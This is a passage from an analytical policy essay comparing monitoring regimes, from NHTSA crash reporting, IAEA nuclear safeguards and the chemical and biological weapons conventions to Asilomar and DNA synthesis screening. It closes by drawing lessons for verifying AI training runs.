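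The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their systems drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The system may not have caused a reported crash, since a car rear-ended at a red light may count. NHTSA says on its data page that some companies had misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and that it was working with them to correct this.

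The new administration kept the order in 2025, despite speculation about a repeal. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* finds that the amended version kept the basic structure but significantly eased some duties. From 16 June 2025, companies had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer had to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing. A fall in reports after that date would therefore be poor evidence of safer cars. NHTSA also began sorting crashes by the system in use before the crash instead of the system fitted to the car, which makes its older and newer charts harder to compare.

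The order is still temporary. It was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had said it would propose a permanent rule before then. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending and modifying the collection of reports. In its filing, it treats the 2025 version of the order as the one in force. Consumer Reports told the agency in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remained essential.

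NHTSA moved quickly in 2021 largely because it already had the power to demand information from car companies and needed no new statute. It requested approval for the paperwork on 29 June and received it the next day. A shock is a weaker explanation, because NHTSA issued no such order for three years after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The administration that took office in January 2021 was probably more willing to use powers that its predecessor had not used.

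### How far these comparisons can be trusted

| Candidate feature | Tanker equipment | Required drug studies | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable duty-holder | Yes: the shipowner | Yes: the company with the approval | Yes: named companies |
| Something observable to check | Yes: tanks and a certificate | Mostly: dates and reports | Partly: serious crashes leave other records |
| Low cost or few regulated parties | No | No: trials are expensive | Yes |
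| An agency with powers and budget | Yes: port authorities | Partly: an agency, but without this power | Yes |
| Existing practice at leading firms | For crude oil washing only | Yes: written commitments | Little |
| A shocking event | Yes: accidents | Yes: Vioxx | Yes, but three years earlier |
| Weak organised opposition | No | No | Unclear |
| A default if details arrive late | Yes: the threat of double hulls | Yes: fees about to lapse | No |

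Before the rule changed in each of these three cases, everyone could identify who would have to meet it, and a body that could receive the results already existed. Calls for change that failed may have had the same features, but we can't tell how many did from three cases that succeeded.

In each case, several things also changed at once. Tanker owners faced a more visible duty and a harsher penalty, drug companies got deadlines along with the threat of fines, and carmakers got a deadline, a form and a regulator that might check it. A before-and-after comparison can show at most the combined effect of these changes. It may not show even that, because legislators tend to act after an unusually bad period, and an ordinary year afterwards will look like an improvement.

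The new rule can also create the data that people use to judge it. NHTSA's order clearly changed how much the agency knew, but nobody can tell from its reports whether the order made the cars safer, because the agency had no comparable count of crashes from the voluntary years.

The tanker rules help avoid some of these problems because they depended on when a ship was built. A large tanker from 1979 could use crude oil washing alone, while one from 1980 needed separate ballast tanks. Ships from the two years had similar owners, carried similar cargoes and visited the same ports. If separate tanks were much more common on the newer ships, the rule is a better explanation than a gradual change in shipbuilding, though some owners may have ordered early to avoid it.

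## Nuclear, chemical and biological controls compared

An inspector on board a ship can see whether it has ballast tanks, but a government with a secret weapons programme can hide whole factories. Nearly every country has joined the main treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors measure plutonium and visit chemical plants, but the biological treaty has no inspections.

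### From one treaty article to eight kilograms of plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, those other members must accept safeguards, which are checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses into bombs. The article leaves the method of checking to an agreement that each country must conclude with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that joined at the start had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have an agreement in force within another 18 months. Many missed the deadline, some by decades, though most of those had little or no nuclear material.

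Diplomats could build on the IAEA's existing safeguards system. The 1965 version, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces, applied only to the plants and materials that a country had submitted. In 1971 an IAEA committee finished a much broader model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, under which a country accepts safeguards on nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on its territory or under its control. The agency's board asked its director general to use this text as the basis for negotiations with every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

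Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator of a plant measures everything and works out what is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40, ships 50 and then finds 107 has 3 kg unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, and the figure allows for material lost in manufacturing. The number is open to dispute, since the Nagasaki bomb contained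 only about 6 kg, but inspectors need some number to plan their work.

They also need a detection time. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, on the assumption that everything else for the bomb is ready. The IAEA sets these goals for countries where it hasn't ruled out undeclared material:

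| Material | Detection goal | Visits a year to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, before use in a reactor | One month | About 12 |
| The same materials in spent fuel | Three months | About 4 |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | One year | About 1 |

Suppose a country stores 40 kg of separated plutonium, or five significant quantities of 8 kg each. Inspectors should visit about 12 times a year, so if someone removes 8 kg the day after a visit, the next visit should reveal it within about a month. If the same plutonium were still in spent fuel, four visits a year would be enough, because a thief would first have to separate it chemically. A store with only 4 kg would get at most one routine inspection a year, because the model agreement sets that limit for facilities with 5 kg of plutonium or less.

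The monthly goal is a compromise. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly visit might come too late.

The model agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a plant, which mattered to countries with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan. For a large plutonium plant, the yearly maximum for routine inspection is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the number of kilograms it holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. The maximum therefore only doubles when the amount of plutonium quadruples, from 600 inspector-days at 400 kg to 1,200 at 1,600 kg.

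Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its annual accounts are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive secret weapons programme that the IAEA's annual visits to declared facilities had almost entirely missed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017).

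Much of Iraq's nuclear programme was far from any declared site, where ordinary safeguards were unlikely ever to have found it, as Australia's foreign ministry explains in *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*. Some of it was in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, but they couldn't go in because routine inspections covered only agreed "strategic points". Although the IAEA could have done some things better, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* attributes the failure mainly to the safeguards system itself. Inspectors could tell from the accounts whether declared plutonium had gone missing, but not whether Iraq had undeclared material or plants.

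In 1993 the IAEA and its members began Programme 93+2, a reform they meant to finish in two years, but they didn't agree on the Model Additional Protocol until 1997. Countries that accept the protocol must also declare uranium mines, some research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

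The shock produced much better rules, but countries can refuse them. The protocol was in force in 129 countries by October 2017 and, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count, in 138 by December 2021. A country that accepts it may get fewer routine visits, since the IAEA can relax its detection goals once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared material. That is an incentive for an honest government with a large nuclear industry, but not for a government with something to hide. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

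The countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons have the lightest duties. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### Why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not

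The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Negotiators separated the two subjects around 1970, largely because a ban on making biological weapons looked easier to agree on. Many governments doubted that such weapons were useful in battle, and the United States had already renounced its own. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore came quickly and had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention took until 1993, and its members have to declare chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

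Many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now an ingredient of plastics. The chemical convention deals with this by sorting chemicals into three schedules:

| Schedule | Example | Plants a country must declare | Plants open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin | Those making more than tiny amounts | All declared plants |
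| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year for most of these chemicals | Above 10 tonnes |
| 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year is below the limits for both declaration and inspection. At 50 tonnes the government must declare the plant, and at 250 inspectors can visit. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so in practice the convention has relied on routine declarations and inspections.

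Lists like these go out of date. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, though the convention already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon. Members added them to Schedule 1 the following year.

| Part of the test | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States without nuclear weapons | Every member | Every member must obey the ban, but none has to monitor |
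| On what and when | Nuclear material in peaceful use, continuously | Scheduled chemicals above set amounts, every year | No trigger |
| What they must do | Keep accounts and admit inspectors | Declare plants and admit inspectors | Nothing specific |
| Who receives the result, by when | The IAEA, within 30 days of the month's end | The OPCW, within 90 days of the year's end | Nobody |
| Who checks, with what consequence | The IAEA, whose board can report a breach to the UN Security Council | The OPCW, which can refer serious cases to the UN | No inspectors, but a member can complain to the Security Council |

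Members of the biological convention agreed in the 1980s to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many have never done so regularly. Meanwhile the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

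Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to fill the gap. By 2001 they had a draft of about 210 pages that would have required declarations of certain laboratories and factories, visits to some of them, investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies and biodefence work. The talks, which required consensus, then collapsed.

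Quantity explains the difference between chemical and biological controls better than dual use does. Dual use can't be the whole explanation, though it is a common one, because chemical controls cover phosgene, which is dual-use too. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material, so inspectors can ignore plants that handle less than a threshold amount. Bacteria multiply, so a small sample and an ordinary fermenter can produce a dangerous amount in days. No biological threshold equivalent to the 8 kg used for plutonium would exclude ordinary laboratories and still cover every dangerous one.

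That also makes cheating harder to detect, though not always impossible. In 1995, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the government couldn't account for tonnes of imported growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria feed on. Iraq then admitted making biological agents. But those inspectors had far wider powers than the protocol would have given, because Iraq had just lost a war. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make a secret programme riskier and more expensive. In Fearon's terms, the two sides disagreed about whether visits would shorten the detection lag enough for a deal to hold.

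American chemical manufacturers helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections and supported ratification, partly because the convention restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But the American drug industry opposed routine visits to its plants, where a visitor might learn about a valuable strain or process. The chemical inspectors had rules for protecting secrets, so this problem could be solved, but drug companies had less to gain from solving it because their exports faced no comparable threat.

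US politics helps explain why the biological weapons talks failed in 2001, but it only partly explains why they failed at all. The Bush administration, which took office that January, distrusted such agreements. But officials under President Clinton had also disagreed about visits, and other countries objected to parts of the text. In 1997 a Republican Senate had approved the chemical convention by 74 votes to 26. The contrast suggests that measurable amounts and industry support helped the chemical convention a great deal, though two treaties can't show how much each mattered.

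In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. That December the American delegation still proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol. The attacks led Congress to tighten the rules for American laboratories that held dangerous pathogens, but they did not lead to an international inspectorate.

Governments are again discussing verification under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 member states. A working group is due to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. After its August session it had five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to advise on science and technology but still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of materials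 and equipment. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Sixteen months from Asilomar to federal guidelines

Biologists succeeded much faster with genetic engineering. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976.

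The guidelines banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Institutions that received NIH money had to set up local committees to oversee the work, and scientists had to report serious accidents. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding. These conditions met most of the five-part test, though the NIH relied heavily on universities to check themselves.

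This was possible partly because few laboratories had the skills the experiments needed, and because the NIH already paid for much of the research and could add conditions to grants without a new statute. The scientists who would have to follow the rules also wrote much of their content. Most importantly, those scientists had stopped work. The pause worked like the strict default in Fearon's model, because each month without rules meant lost experiments. Companies that oppose a monitoring law, by contrast, can usually carry on as before while they argue.

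Speed also depended on a narrow agenda and little public involvement. Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and members of the public had almost no part in the decisions. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected in 1976 when Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments. The city council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of citizens, which allowed the work with extra safeguards. Also in 1976, Britain put trade unionists and representatives of the public on its national advisory group.

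The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. Congress considered bills to cover everyone in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. As experience suggested that the risks were lower than scientists had feared, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

### Twenty years of advice on screening DNA orders

Laboratories can now order DNA by mail. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a supplier that hadn't properly vetted the purchase. That same year, a federal advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point of sale.

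*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations had by then begun to develop screening software, and that the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research grants. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. It arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

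The new policy comes much closer than its predecessors to an operational requirement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

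The policy also applies the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government and lets private individuals sue on its behalf for a share of the money recovered. A technician who knows that a laboratory bought from an uncertified supplier therefore has a financial reason to report it, whereas the rejected job candidates in New York couldn't tell that software had been involved.

Mandatory screening is still rare, however:

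| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Purchases only from certified suppliers | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States, other buyers | Bills in both houses of Congress | No federal requirement |
| California | Statute on purchases by public universities | In effect |
| European Union | Proposed duty on all sellers, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
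| New Zealand | Bill with a duty to screen | Stalled |
| United Kingdom | National guidance from 2024 | Voluntary |

The American policy leaves out private buyers, although an estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes several practical gaps that experts see. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that buyers could split a dangerous order among suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. NIST has to do most of the checking without secure funding.

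Screening by suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids is also patchy. Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. This doesn't measure the share of orders that go unscreened, because large suppliers commonly screen and others may do so without publishing it. Zakaria and colleagues also describe a more direct test, in which researchers posing as an organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 members of the industry's own screening consortium.

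Large DNA manufacturers want a law requiring screening, partly because screening costs money and their competitors can skip it, so organised opposition doesn't explain the delay well. In June 2026 they signed an open letter for compulsory screening with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories. One of the bills, from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Like the House bill on incident reporting, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

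Mehta and Hopkins argue that there is now an opportunity to act because a recognised problem, workable solutions and political support coincide. They count 18 federal actions since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But the 18 include letters, strategies and bills, and only the 2024 framework set a condition for buyers, so attention grew much faster than obligations did. They also blame gridlock in Congress, which is consistent with presidents twice acting through grant conditions while the bills were pending. Another difference from Asilomar is that suppliers never stopped selling, so delay didn't harm them as it had harmed the scientists of 1975.

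### Which lessons carry over to AI

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. The agency's central method, material accounting, would not work for AI models. It detects the theft of plutonium by checking whether any is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A thief could also start using the copy within hours, so monthly inspections would be far too late.

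The chips that train models are easier to count. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. They would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so inspectors would have to check at least once a month to catch a secret training run before it finished. A hidden cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days. This calculation follows the IAEA's method, with the threshold in place of the significant quantity and training time in place of conversion time. But better training methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly because it depends on physics.

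Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI treaties, argued in 2023 that governments could reduce the difficulties of verifying such treaties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if they prepared in time. The preparations would include ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system that governments could extend later. Iraq shows why they would need to be able to extend it, since counting chips in declared data centres wouldn't reveal an undeclared one.

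Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is much more sceptical and calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The history of the biological convention supports some of that doubt. Verifying an agreement on how people use AI in biology would require detecting small-scale work on ordinary equipment, as the 2001 protocol would have, and also conversations with a model that may run on a private computer. Both positions can be right, because Baker was writing mainly about training that needs thousands of specialised chips, which is far easier to detect.

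The actors also differ, because nuclear safeguards bind governments. The states with the most advanced weapons exempted themselves from the full requirements, and a similar exemption for the United States and China would leave out most leading AI developers.

A single country could require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers and report suspicious training runs, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. The rule would miss developers that own their data centres. Grant conditions like those that followed Asilomar would reach even fewer developers, because private investors pay for most frontier AI. Those developers also keep working while legislators negotiate. Amodei's proposed wait would impose a pause, but it would end after 60 to 90 days whether or not anyone had finished the checks. The biologists' pause pushed them towards an agreement because, for the riskier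 experiments, it was meant to last until there were precautions to follow.
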